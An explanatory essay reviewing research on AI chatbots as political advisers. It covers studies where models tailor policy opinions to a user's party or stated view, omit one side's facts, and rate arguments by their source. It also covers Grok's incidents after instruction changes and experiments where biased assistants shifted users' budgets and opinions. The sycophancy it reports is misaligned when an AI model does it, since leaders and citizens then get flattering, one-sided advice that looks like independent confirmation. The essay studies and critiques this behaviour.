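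Another of its tests changed only the source of an argument for nuclear power in Switzerland. When the argument was attributed to KOF, an economic research institute at a Zurich university, the model rated its strength at 0.78 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the same words were attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power, the rating fell to 0.58, because the model judged it implausible that the foundation would make that argument. Many people would instead take an argument more seriously when it comes from someone who usually opposes its conclusion.

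This matters because proposals that cross party lines are rare and useful. If a trade union supported weaker job protection, a minister would want to know why, but a model that reasoned this way might rate the union's argument lower because it was out of character.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi 2026), by Michele Loi, a co-author of AlgorithmWatch's article, explains the method more fully. In 26 tests, one AI model questioned another and a judge scored the conversation. The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. In a typical test, the same argument came up about seven times in one conversation, each time with a different source, so a later rating could depend on the earlier ones as well as on the source. In eight of the tests, the ratings didn't change. In two others, Claude responded in opposite ways to an argument from an unexpected source. It lowered its rating of an argument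 for Germany's limit on public borrowing from 0.65 to 0.60 when the argument came from Esken, whose party usually wants more public investment. But it raised its rating of an argument for loosening the limit from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument came from Christian Lindner, a well-known supporter of the limit, because his change of mind seemed telling.

Loi then ran a larger study with the design fixed in advance, each rating in a separate conversation, and 2,976 usable ratings in total. For the American part, he took one argument based on national security and another based on civil rights, and attributed each to CODEPINK, a left-wing antiwar group, and to College Republicans. These are the average ratings from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol:

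| Argument | From CODEPINK | From College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The model's rating depended on how well the source and the argument seemed to fit. There was a gap of 0.28 between the two groups on national security and almost no gap on civil rights. A general preference for Republicans would have helped them about the same amount on both arguments, and if one text were better, its rating would have been higher by the same amount for both groups. GPT-4o showed no sizable effect of this kind on any pair, so the tendency varies between systems and an office can't assume that its own model has it.

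### Thirteen models and nine kinds of American

The emails from Esken and Merz combined a user's opinion with the user's identity, but a larger test separates the two. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 450 short news reports on policy, each with evidence for both the left and the right, and asked for an opinion. Some versions described the user as one of nine political types, such as "Progressive Left" or "Committed Conservatives". In others, the user argued for one side without revealing who they were. Some versions included both the description and the argument. Three AI judges scored the answers from −10 to +10.

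A description of the user was enough to move all 13 models towards the views they would predict for such a person. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, moved by as much as 9 points for right-wing users and 7 for left-wing ones. A stated opinion also moved most models towards the user. Llama 3.3 had one of the smallest responses to the description but the largest response to opinion, with a gap of 10.3 points between users who argued for the right and users who argued for the left. Kimi moved away from the user's stated opinion, so a test that only stated opinions would have made it look independent. Across the 13 models, those that responded more to the description tended to respond less to opinion (a correlation of −0.76).

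The judges also recorded whether each answer left anything out, which is closer to the range of options than a left-right score is.

| What the model knew about the user | Answers that treated one position as the only defensible one | Answers that left out one side's facts or arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| Identity | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

A leader can keep his opinion on a bill to himself, as Han Fei advised, but he can't easily hide his party from an AI adviser. A model's training data usually includes text about any well-known politician, and the standing instructions of a tool set up for his office may name him. DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, expects the United States to get a model built around the Oval Office, which would always have information about whom it was advising.

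The test could exaggerate the effect, because its instructions said that the model was writing for a user with the given background, which invites tailoring. Fu and colleagues warn that answers tailored to identity look fairly balanced and are hard to detect, but this may be partly because the instructions also told the model not to mention the user's background. Another AI model wrote the news reports and the users' opinions. On a sample of 100 answers, the AI judges' scores agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.63). The 13 models did not include Claude, Gemini or Grok, three of the systems that leaders are known to have used. The test could also understate the effect, because each test was a single exchange and a model may adapt more over a long conversation.

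Giving the model its own political identity changed its initial positions but hardly changed how far a user could shift them toward the user's own views. A model with a right-wing persona would still move left when advising a left-wing minister.

These results can be consistent with the Financial Times test, in which chatbots that had information about users' politics moderated those users' views. Suppose a chatbot answers an unknown user at −2 and a conservative who stands at +8 at +4. It has moved six points towards the conservative but is still pulling him towards the center. An experiment by Törnberg and Schimmel, cited in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, also found both lean and mirroring, as models became less liberal when the user was identified as conservative.

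The wording of a question can have a similar effect without any information about the user. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tests loaded terms and built-in premises, as well as the user's biography, across several countries. Peter Kyle's question about why businesses were "so slow" to adopt AI had the built-in premise that they were slow. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) separates agreement with the user from deference to a source by attributing the same wrong answer either to a verified expert or to a user who claims expertise. The two tendencies are "not interchangeable", according to the paper's title. A president who pastes in his intelligence agency's view instead of his own to avoid flattery may therefore find that the model defers to the agency.

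### What a flatterer's agreement is worth

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* traces sycophancy to post-training, since the people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer agreeable ones. Companies can also accidentally make a model too flattering. OpenAI did this with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, which it withdrew within days, and every leader who used ChatGPT that week was using the same flattering model.

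Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist at Columbia University, warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026) that AI may amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". In an earlier book, *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), she found that leaders judged a rival state's intentions largely from personal impressions and their own theories, and often gave little weight to the indicators their intelligence agencies preferred. A chatbot could make such judgments appear to have outside confirmation.

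A simple example shows how much false confirmation can inflate a leader's confidence. Suppose a president is 60% sure that his plan is right, and his adviser judges such plans correctly 80% of the time. If an honest adviser agrees, the president should become 86% sure. If the adviser echoes him half the time and judges honestly otherwise, agreement should raise his confidence only to 69%. If the adviser always echoes him, it should stay at 60%. A president who mistakes either of these last two advisers for an honest one will be too confident by 17 or 26 percentage points, respectively.

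An objection from the adviser who echoes the president half the time is as informative as one from an honest adviser. He objects only when he is judging honestly, so his objection should also lower the president's confidence to 27%. A leader can reasonably ignore a chatbot's praise for his plan and still take its objections seriously.

### Who decides what counts as neutral

The companies make most of these choices, and some publish their rules. OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 told its models to take an objective point of view by default, describe the significant views fairly, and give the strongest case for a position when a user asked. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should give balanced information on political subjects and generally not volunteer its opinions on divisive ones.

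In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of even-handedness. It sent each model pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as one for an essay in favor of the Democrats' health policy and one in favor of the Republicans', and graded whether the two answers were equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94% and Llama 4 66%. A model that flattered both sides equally could also score well, so the test is much better at detecting political lean than agreement with the user. Anthropic also measured how often the answers acknowledged opposing arguments, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 28% of its answers. Some requests asked for one-sided essays, where a counterargument might be out of place, but a minister who gets such an essay won't learn the other side's arguments from it.

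Neutrality can also make a model less useful. Free Systems describes asking GPT-5.4 how to vote in a Florida congressional race. The model declined to recommend anyone and summarized the candidates' claims. If a candidate said he cared about affordability, the model repeated this without checking his voting record. An adviser that treats every factual dispute as a matter of opinion can't tell a minister which of two lobbyists' papers on rent control has its facts wrong.

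Grok shows how quickly an owner can change a model's politics. In July 2025 xAI added a line to Grok's standing instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X, and the company removed the line. Users of the next version noticed that it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering a contested question, and xAI changed the instructions again. People discovered both problems because Grok answers in public. If it had given the same answers privately to a few hundred officials, the problems might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

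Governments have also started to set rules. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into contracts, ask suppliers for documents such as usage policies and model descriptions, give users a way to report biased answers, and update their buying procedures by March 11, 2026.

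The order applies only to models the federal government buys, although a company may prefer to maintain one version for all its customers. It also makes the person receiving the advice responsible for deciding whether it is neutral, and a president of either party could use that power to define his opponents' ideas as bias. The order does little about sycophancy because it allows partisan judgments that the user prompted, so a model that agreed with each successive president could comply.

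China's rules openly require a particular politics. Under measures in force since August 2023, AI services for the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that undermines state power or national unity. To pass a test set by a 2024 technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a list of questions it should not answer, but no more than 5% of a second list on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. Because of the second list, a company cannot pass by having its model avoid politics altogether, and the model has to give acceptable answers about the political system.

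The measures exempt organizations that use AI without offering it to the public, so Chinese officials could legally have a franker model than citizens do. But if their tool is built on a public model, it will probably retain much of that model's training. The same applies to foreign governments that download Chinese models.

The rules don't produce uniform results. In the Financial Times test, DeepSeek steered Americans about as far towards the center-left as GPT and Gemini did. Loi describes an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which another DeepSeek model agreed 85% with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence. When the same statement was attributed to "a person from China", agreement fell to zero, and the model's response cited the one-China principle.

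### Rival leaders who hear only themselves

Mirroring preserves some competition. Suppose two leaders from opposite parties each have time to hear four of eight serious policies on rents, and each side has proposed four. An adviser that leans left gives both leaders the four left-wing policies. A balanced adviser gives both the same two from each side, so again only four policies reach anyone. A mirroring adviser gives each leader his own side's four, so all eight reach a leader. If the two govern different countries, or one succeeds the other, they may eventually try more policies between them than they would if everyone shared a balanced adviser.

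As a result, each leader hears nothing from the other side. He is less likely to notice a fault that his opponents have already found, or a compromise that both parties could pass. He will also be worse at judging the results of the other leader's policy, since he has never heard why anyone expected it to work.

The figure of all eight policies is also optimistic, because it assumes that the model knows each side's ideas well. When Spangher and colleagues had models write as a trade union, the models did not become much more likely to make the arguments that unions make. The Japanese result also suggests a limited knowledge of each side, since left-leaning users all got the same party out of several. Rival leaders are more likely to keep their opposed conclusions but support them with a narrower set of proposals than their own parties could have given them. South Korea's politicians got opposed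 answers from Gemini but no new proposals.

Mirroring also favors views that a leader already holds. No British prime minister held monetarist views in 1970, so an adviser that mirrored the prime minister would have had no reason to mention monetarism. A few years later, the same adviser could have been very useful to Thatcher. When a leader disagrees with the people around her, a chatbot that mirrors her views supports her position, and her government hears two views instead of one. If her staff already agree with her, the chatbot repeats the view they share, and she may think it is an independent source.

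## Experiments on people who take AI advice

A slanted or repetitive chatbot affects policy only if its users adopt its suggestions. Researchers can test whether they do by giving one group a biased AI system and another group a neutral one or none, then comparing what people write or decide. Nearly all participants so far have been paid volunteers rather than politicians, and few experiments counted distinct ideas, let alone policy options. These experiments are still the best evidence on whether people adopt an AI's suggestions.

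### A city budget

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to a leader's work. The researchers asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to imagine being the mayor of a city and divide the city's remaining money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Each participant made a first allocation, showed it to a chatbot for comment, discussed it for at least three messages, and made a final allocation. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot and didn't tell them that it might be biased. All three versions ran on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, with hidden instructions.

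People moved their budgets towards the chatbot's politics, even when it opposed their own party. The table gives the average change in each item's share of the budget, in percentage points.

| Item | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

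Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut an average of $5.7 million from education and added $5.5 million to veterans' services, compared with their own first division of $100 million. When the chatbot opposed the participant's politics, four of the eight changes were statistically significant relative to the neutral chatbot's users: both parties' changes to education, the Democrats' change to veterans' services and the Republicans' change to public safety. When the chatbot shared the participant's politics, all eight changes were significant. An adviser who shares a leader's politics can therefore also change her decision, by pushing her further in the direction she already leaned.

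Nearly half of the participants (48%) asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, while 20% asked for facts. Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 classify the chatbots' arguments and found no significant difference in persuasion techniques between the biased chatbots and the neutral one. The biased chatbots differed in what they emphasized, with the conservative one talking more about security and the liberal one more about fairness.

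The same people also discussed two obscure subjects with their chatbot, including covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. About 81% began by asking the chatbot to explain the subject. On subjects that liberals usually support, members of both parties who used the conservative chatbot had about four times the odds of a more conservative shift as users of the neutral one. The liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one on these subjects, because the neutral one had already moved both parties to the left. A questionnaire would not have predicted this leftward shift, since the neutral chatbot had refused to take a position on 76% of the Political Compass quiz questions.

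Only 54% of participants who used a biased chatbot noticed the bias, and they were swayed about as much as those who didn't notice it. People who said they knew more about AI than most were swayed less in a few comparisons, and Fisher and colleagues suggest teaching people about AI as a remedy. Both findings are weak because the groups were small and the researchers couldn't randomly assign who noticed the bias or who knew about AI.

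The budget task is good evidence that AI advice can change priorities, but weaker evidence about whether it affects the range of options. All four items were on the page from the start, so the chatbot could not hide any of them. The researchers also didn't report whether the final budgets became more alike. They had told the chatbots to be partisan on each subject, so a commercial model with a milder lean would probably have a smaller effect.

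### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Aides spend much of their time drafting, and many word processors and email programs now suggest how to finish a sentence. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) began this line of research with an experiment that asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested text whenever they paused, and the researchers had instructed it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

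People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. Their answers to a later survey also moved towards its side. Of those whose assistant favored social media, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the task took about six minutes. Convenience explains only part of the assistant's influence. People with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without its help, and those who spent four to six minutes on the post still wrote differently from people who wrote alone, though by about half as much as those who rushed.

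Few of them noticed. When the assistant agreed with the writer, only 10% thought its suggestions were unbalanced. When it disagreed, 30% did.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two further experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers published in 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in schools. Those who saw AI suggestions favoring the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to that position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing and shifted less, so the arguments alone don't account for the change.

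The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified food or fracking. Their views moved towards the assistant's, while the control group's didn't change. Warning some participants about the bias before they started, or telling others about it right after they finished, made no difference.

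Labels have been just as ineffective. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author. Warnings may work better before a conversation than before a writing task. In one American experiment, the strongest of several messages about political bias in AI reduced the persuasive effect of a short ChatGPT conversation by 28%. A note at the top of a government briefing that a model helped write it would be useful for the record, but it probably wouldn't do much to protect the reader.

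### How suggestions become the writer's own ideas

People's opinions can shift without any policy being dropped from consideration. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to the range of options because it examined which subjects people wrote about. The researchers interviewed 19 people who had just written with an opinionated assistant, playing back a recording of each session, and reanalyzed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

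Most interviewees started with their own ideas, such as writing about friends they had made online during the pandemic. When they paused, a suggestion appeared within a second or two, and they stopped thinking about what to say and began deciding whether they agreed with it. If they did, they usually accepted it and added an example from their own lives. One person had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news and harassment, because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Some people who rejected a suggestion argued against it, so they still wrote about the subject it raised.

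People felt in control throughout because they could delete anything. But they could judge only the ideas they saw, and agreement is a low standard. A minister's aide could sincerely agree with every housing policy a model lists and still never think of the one he would have come up with on his own.

The reanalysis fits these accounts. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of its users' finished text. People who saw at least one suggestion on a subject had four times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in words they typed without help. These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever the writer had already begun, so someone who mentioned addiction would get more suggestions about it. The differences between the groups are better evidence, since the assistants were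 assigned at random. Each assistant's users covered a narrower set of subjects than people who wrote alone.

Some of that narrowing came from the experimental design, in which each assistant argued only one side. Bhat and colleagues accept that an assistant without an assigned opinion might have less effect. They also found that AI text made up about 31% of the average essay but saved only about 7.5% of the time. Participants apparently used the rest of the potential saving to read suggestions, which left them less time to think.

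### Better work that is more alike

Other experiments measure variety across a whole group. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Six hundred readers rated the stories by people who could get up to five ideas about 8% higher for novelty than those by people who worked alone, and the less creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to each other than those written alone.

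Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, describe an experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which people who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but their ideas were more like one another's. Suppose five aides working alone each list four ideas, all different, so the minister gets 20. With a chatbot, each aide lists six ideas, four that everyone lists and two that no one else does, so the minister gets only 14 different ideas (4 + 5 × 2).

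Experiments differ on whether AI makes people's writing more alike only through the text it supplies or also by changing what they write themselves. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with a post-trained version. Only the post-trained model made the essays more alike, and the parts people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. In the sessions that Bhat and colleagues analyzed, the suggestions also affected what people typed themselves. The most likely reason is that those assistants were slanted toward an opinion and Padmakumar and He's were not. If so, an aide who uses an ordinary model could keep his own ideas by writing more of the paper himself, but this would be less effective with a slanted model.

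In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues found that showing people a high share of AI examples made the group's ideas more varied, not less, though individual ideas were no more creative. More than 800 people from over 40 countries thought of unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing either earlier participants' ideas alone or a mixture of those and ChatGPT's. The mixture gave people AI ideas alongside human ones, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers had only the AI's ideas or their own. This difference suggests that a chatbot is more likely to widen a leader's range of options if she consults it alongside her human advisers than if it replaces them.

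The result also depends on which kind of variety is measured. Inoshita and colleagues had GPT-5 mini revise each of 1,375 student essays in three ways. The essays were about the American Electoral College and limiting car use. After revision, they varied 70% to 78% less in how they connected their points, but more in their use of multiple perspectives. A more specific request, for a stronger argument and counterarguments, also increased the variation in how deeply they argued. A program revised every essay and no student chose what to keep, so this wasn't an experiment on users. But it suggests that briefings could start to look alike before their content becomes similar.

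*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* adds evidence from outside the laboratory. The review cites research in which writing styles on Reddit and in scientific papers became less varied as people adopted AI, and in which college application essays were converging on the stories institutions favor. Its explanation is that what people see around them affects which memories and ideas come to mind, so giving millions of people the same cue makes them likely to think of similar things. But most of the evidence it cites on actual users concerns style, and ministries have always written in much the same style while disagreeing on policy.

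### What officials have done so far

There seems to be no published experiment on whether AI advice changes the policies that civil servants, legislators or ministers' staff propose, but surveys show that many of them use AI. Penta Group, an advisory firm, questioned 2,060 American federal policymakers and senior staff in early 2026. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, the same share as for experts and web searches, and up from 17% the year before. "Informs" could mean anything from checking a date to choosing a policy, so the increase is more meaningful than the level. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that congressional staff use AI to prepare questions for hearings and to draft amendments.

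In the study closest to an experiment on advice, Burlacu, in *GenAI*, asked 813 policymakers in Italy to choose between summaries of research evidence that differed in price, delivery time and whether experts, an AI or an AI with expert review had produced them. The policymakers strongly disliked summaries by AI alone, even after accounting for savings of time and money. They preferred AI with expert review to either experts or AI alone. Telling them that researchers had validated the model for this kind of work made them more willing to accept it. The results varied with policymakers' attitudes towards AI but not with their roles.

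This is more reassuring about errors than about omissions, because an expert who reviews a summary may catch a false claim but has to think of a missing study without a prompt. The policymakers also chose only which summary to order, and nobody tested what they would have done after reading one.

Advisers to the Mexico City legislature make a similar distinction. *Governing Before Rules. Shadow AI among Legislative Advisors in Mexico City* surveyed 42 of them, and half used AI for supporting tasks such as summarizing documents and preparing early drafts. They rejected letting it write final legal text without supervision. Supervision at that stage protects the wording of the law, but options are most likely to drop out in the early draft, and most of the choices will have been made by the time advisers check the final text.

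Most research inside government has been on other questions. Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, ran an experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland, but they measured how well staff performed complex tasks. Public Service Research Group's *The future of Generative AI in policy work* (2025) reports the views of 37 senior Australian officials on how they use AI and expect to use it. A planned trial in Sri Lanka, *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, will test whether access to a specialized AI system changes the use of evidence in economic policymaking, and is due to end in January 2028.

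One study of actual legislation counts against the worry. Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?* found that members of the US Congress had widely adopted AI, but that the ideological content of the bills they proposed was no different. Nor were the members more productive, after accounting for their earlier productivity. The study has a single author and no random assignment. It could also miss a narrowing within each party, because Democrats and Republicans could stay equally far apart while the bills on each side became more alike, much as the models in Japan sent left-leaning voters to a single party. Still, if AI had already greatly changed what legislators propose, the study would probably have found some sign of it.

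### Thinking first

Deciding what they think before consulting a chatbot may not reliably protect leaders from being swayed by it. Every participant in the budget experiment had already made an allocation, and many still changed it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a clearer rate of switching, though for a task far from politics. People judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They switched about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and almost never when it agreed.

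Suppose ten ministries each begin with a different plan, and the same chatbot recommends an eleventh to all of them. If each ministry has a one-in-three chance of switching, they will end up with between seven and eight different plans on average. That is a moderate loss of variety, but the chatbot's plan will usually be the most common.

Neither experiment included people who saw the AI's answer first. *Timing Matters* (2025), by Peinuan Qin and colleagues, tested this with 60 people, who used a language model either before or after coming up with ideas alone. Those who started with the model produced fewer original ideas. The experiment was small, but the result fits what the writers told Bhat and colleagues about losing their train of thought. People who think first may still change their minds, but they have at least one option of their own when they choose. On this evidence, Kristersson's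 habit of asking AI for a second opinion is safer than consulting it before forming a view.

### From volunteers to leaders

Experts do rely less on machine advice in some settings, but this doesn't always help them. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that professionals who regularly made forecasts gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than ordinary people did. The advice was good, so the professionals were less accurate as a result. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When the rating was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

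Radiologists can also learn from later tests whether they were right, but ministers rarely get such a clear answer about a housing policy. Most ministers aren't experts on their subject, and they often move to a new department every year or two. So for much of their work, they are closer to the volunteers who began by asking what covenant marriage was than to the radiologists.

Strong prior views protect people from AI persuasion less than one might expect. Democrats and Republicans moved towards the opposing party's chatbot in the budget task, and people shifted their views on the death penalty, about which many have firm opinions. Politicians can also be persuaded, at least by human experts. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed local and state policymakers in the United States and found that they updated towards expert evidence regardless of party. But a leader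 who drops a policy she promised in public faces political damage that no volunteer faced, so AI advice probably matters most on the many decisions about which she has made no promise.

High stakes should make people more careful, and the volunteers had nothing at stake. Jakesch and colleagues paid theirs $1.50, and no real city depended on the budgets that volunteers chose. But leaders are also busier, and people who wrote their post in under 160 seconds were nearly twice as affected by the assistant as those who took four to six minutes. They chose their own pace, so hurrying may not have been the cause, but a minister with thirty papers to read often reads faster than she would like. A decision such as whether to go to war gets days of meetings and many people looking for mistakes. Routine decisions get much less attention, and there are far more of them.

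Unlike the volunteers, leaders also have staff. Several people usually read a proposal before it reaches a minister, and a slanted argument that persuades one aide may not persuade the next. The Institute for Government warns that ministers who consult AI themselves could become overly attached to superficial talking points, and that their private offices would find it harder to prioritise information. But staff are better at removing a bad option than at noticing a missing one. If an aide gets his first list of options from a chatbot, the colleagues who review it are in the same position as the writers who approved each suggestion because they agreed with it. A colleague who wrote her own list before reading his would be much more likely to notice what he had left out.

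## Remedies and how well they work

One proposed remedy is to have a colleague write her own list of options, which takes perhaps half an hour. Others range from subscribing to a second company's chatbot to passing a law on how companies design their chatbots. Researchers have tested only some of these remedies, mostly on volunteers, and there seem to be no published trials in a minister's office.

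### Asking more than one company

The simplest remedy is to put the same question to another company's system. In the essay test by Kim and colleagues, pooling models from five companies instead of using one raised the share of human arguments recovered from about half to 74%. The second system probably contributed more of that gain than the fifth, so a small office can reasonably use just two.

Those models had instructions to make their arguments as different as possible. Repeating a plain question to a second chatbot would add much less, so an aide should first ask her current chatbot for a varied list. If she then tries another chatbot, she should check that it runs on a different model.

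A second AI system is more useful for finding missing options than for confirming a choice, since both systems may share a blind spot. If only one of them mentions a land tax, the minister has another option to look into. The subscription is cheap, but somebody has to read the additional answers, and security rules may prevent officials from using the second system for anything confidential.

### Assigning an AI to disagree

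An aide can also ask a chatbot for the strongest case against a plan, or have it make that case during the meeting. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 120 small groups that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Every group saw a prediction from an AI model whose training had made it biased against Black defendants. Most groups also had a chatbot that played devil's advocate against either the majority's view or the AI model's prediction. Depending on the group, the chatbot posted three criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

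Groups became more accurate when the chatbot replied throughout and challenged the AI's prediction, but the result only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.047). With four versions tested, there was nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one would pass by luck (1 − 0.95^4). If the result holds up, an office should have an AI critic challenge the first chatbot's list of options rather than the minister's opinion.

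Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, report a larger effect. They had 138 groups of three strangers choose among three candidates for a university job. For each candidate, each member saw four facts that the whole group had and two that nobody else had. The members could identify the best candidate only by sharing the facts they alone had. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat, summarized it, prompted quiet members, and argued for another candidate when people seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It did not know which candidate was best. The share of groups in which all three members chose the best candidate rose from 33% to 57%.

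Government meetings often have the same problem. For example, the transport official knows how a plan affects truckers, and the energy official knows how it affects power prices. But the AI's dissent came with summaries and prompts, so the experiment can't isolate the dissent's effect. Success also required a unanimous vote, and groups with AI help were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the gain may have come from help in reaching agreement.

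The group also had all three candidates from the start, so the AI could improve the choice but could not add an option. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that earlier work on AI devil's advocates in teams focused on tasks with answers that researchers could check. Answers about a carbon tax are harder to check, because people who disagree about the tax often disagree about what a good result would be.

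An experiment on groups with unequal power is less encouraging. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people in South Korea into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" and gave them a business decision to make. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bold one. When an AI posted counterarguments at regular intervals, juniors' satisfaction with the decision rose by more than a point on a seven-point scale. But across the experiment, groups followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time.

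In another version, the junior could send an objection privately, and the AI reworded it and posted it as its own. Lee and colleagues expected this to protect juniors, but juniors felt 1.4 points less safe about speaking up, on the same scale, than they did with no AI. Some watched the seniors dismiss their ideas. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. A junior interviewed for *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) thought that if the outcome would be the same, the group might as well save its energy and decide without AI. Lyndon Johnson's officials similarly listened to George Ball's objections to the Vietnam War and carried on.

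Older research had found that assigned dissent works less well than sincere dissent. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared people who really held a minority view with people playing devil's advocate. Some groups knew that the advocate agreed with his assigned position, some knew that he disagreed, and some didn't know what he thought. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any of these advocates. The number and quality of solutions are closer to the range of options than accuracy is. An earlier study had found that a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held.

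One explanation, from the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. An AI devil's advocate won't argue half-heartedly to protect a career, as a human might, but everyone in the room knows that it has nothing at stake. It may be better to use the AI to help someone who sincerely disagrees. An official who opposes a carbon tax could have a chatbot find evidence and tighten her case, then present it under her own name. The experiments did not test this arrangement, but it avoids the problem juniors had in Lee and colleagues' study, where the AI took over their objections.

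### Models for each camp

A party, union or think tank could supply its own AI adviser, and leaders could consult their opponents' systems as well as their allies'. The cheapest way to make one is to give an ordinary model access to the group's documents. Further training costs more but needn't be expensive. In 2023 the researcher David Rozado trained an OpenAI model to give right-leaning answers and reported spending less than $300.

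Attaching documents brings a model's claims closer to what people say, but may also narrow the range of what it says. When Spangher and colleagues gave GPT-5 relevant evidence for its comments on American regulations, a larger share of its claims matched human ones, but its claims covered only 28.6% of what people had said, down from 37.8%. An adviser given a union's library could similarly make the union's usual arguments well but rarely go beyond them.

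Models built by rival camps would probably keep the camps further apart than one shared model would. Within each camp, however, whoever chooses the model's documents could decide what the party thinks. A Conservative Party model built in Britain in 1970 would probably have reflected Edward Heath's policies. People in his own party challenged those policies and founded a separate think tank in 1974. A party with several factions would therefore need several models, or at least one that includes the losing side's papers.

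States can build models too. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a language model whose training data and methods are also public. Its developers trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, about 40% of it not in English. This could help with the gaps in local knowledge that Lucau and Voicu found in Romania. A Swiss union can also check whether its publications were in the training data and train its own version if they weren't, which is more than outsiders could do with the British Treasury's model in the 1970s. The developers left out websites that had opted out of AI training. This respects the owners' wishes, but it could favor campaigners over newspapers, as happened with the chatbots' advice to Japanese voters.

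Apertus is also much weaker than the leading commercial models, so busy officials may not choose it. A public model is more likely to work as a second opinion than as the main adviser.

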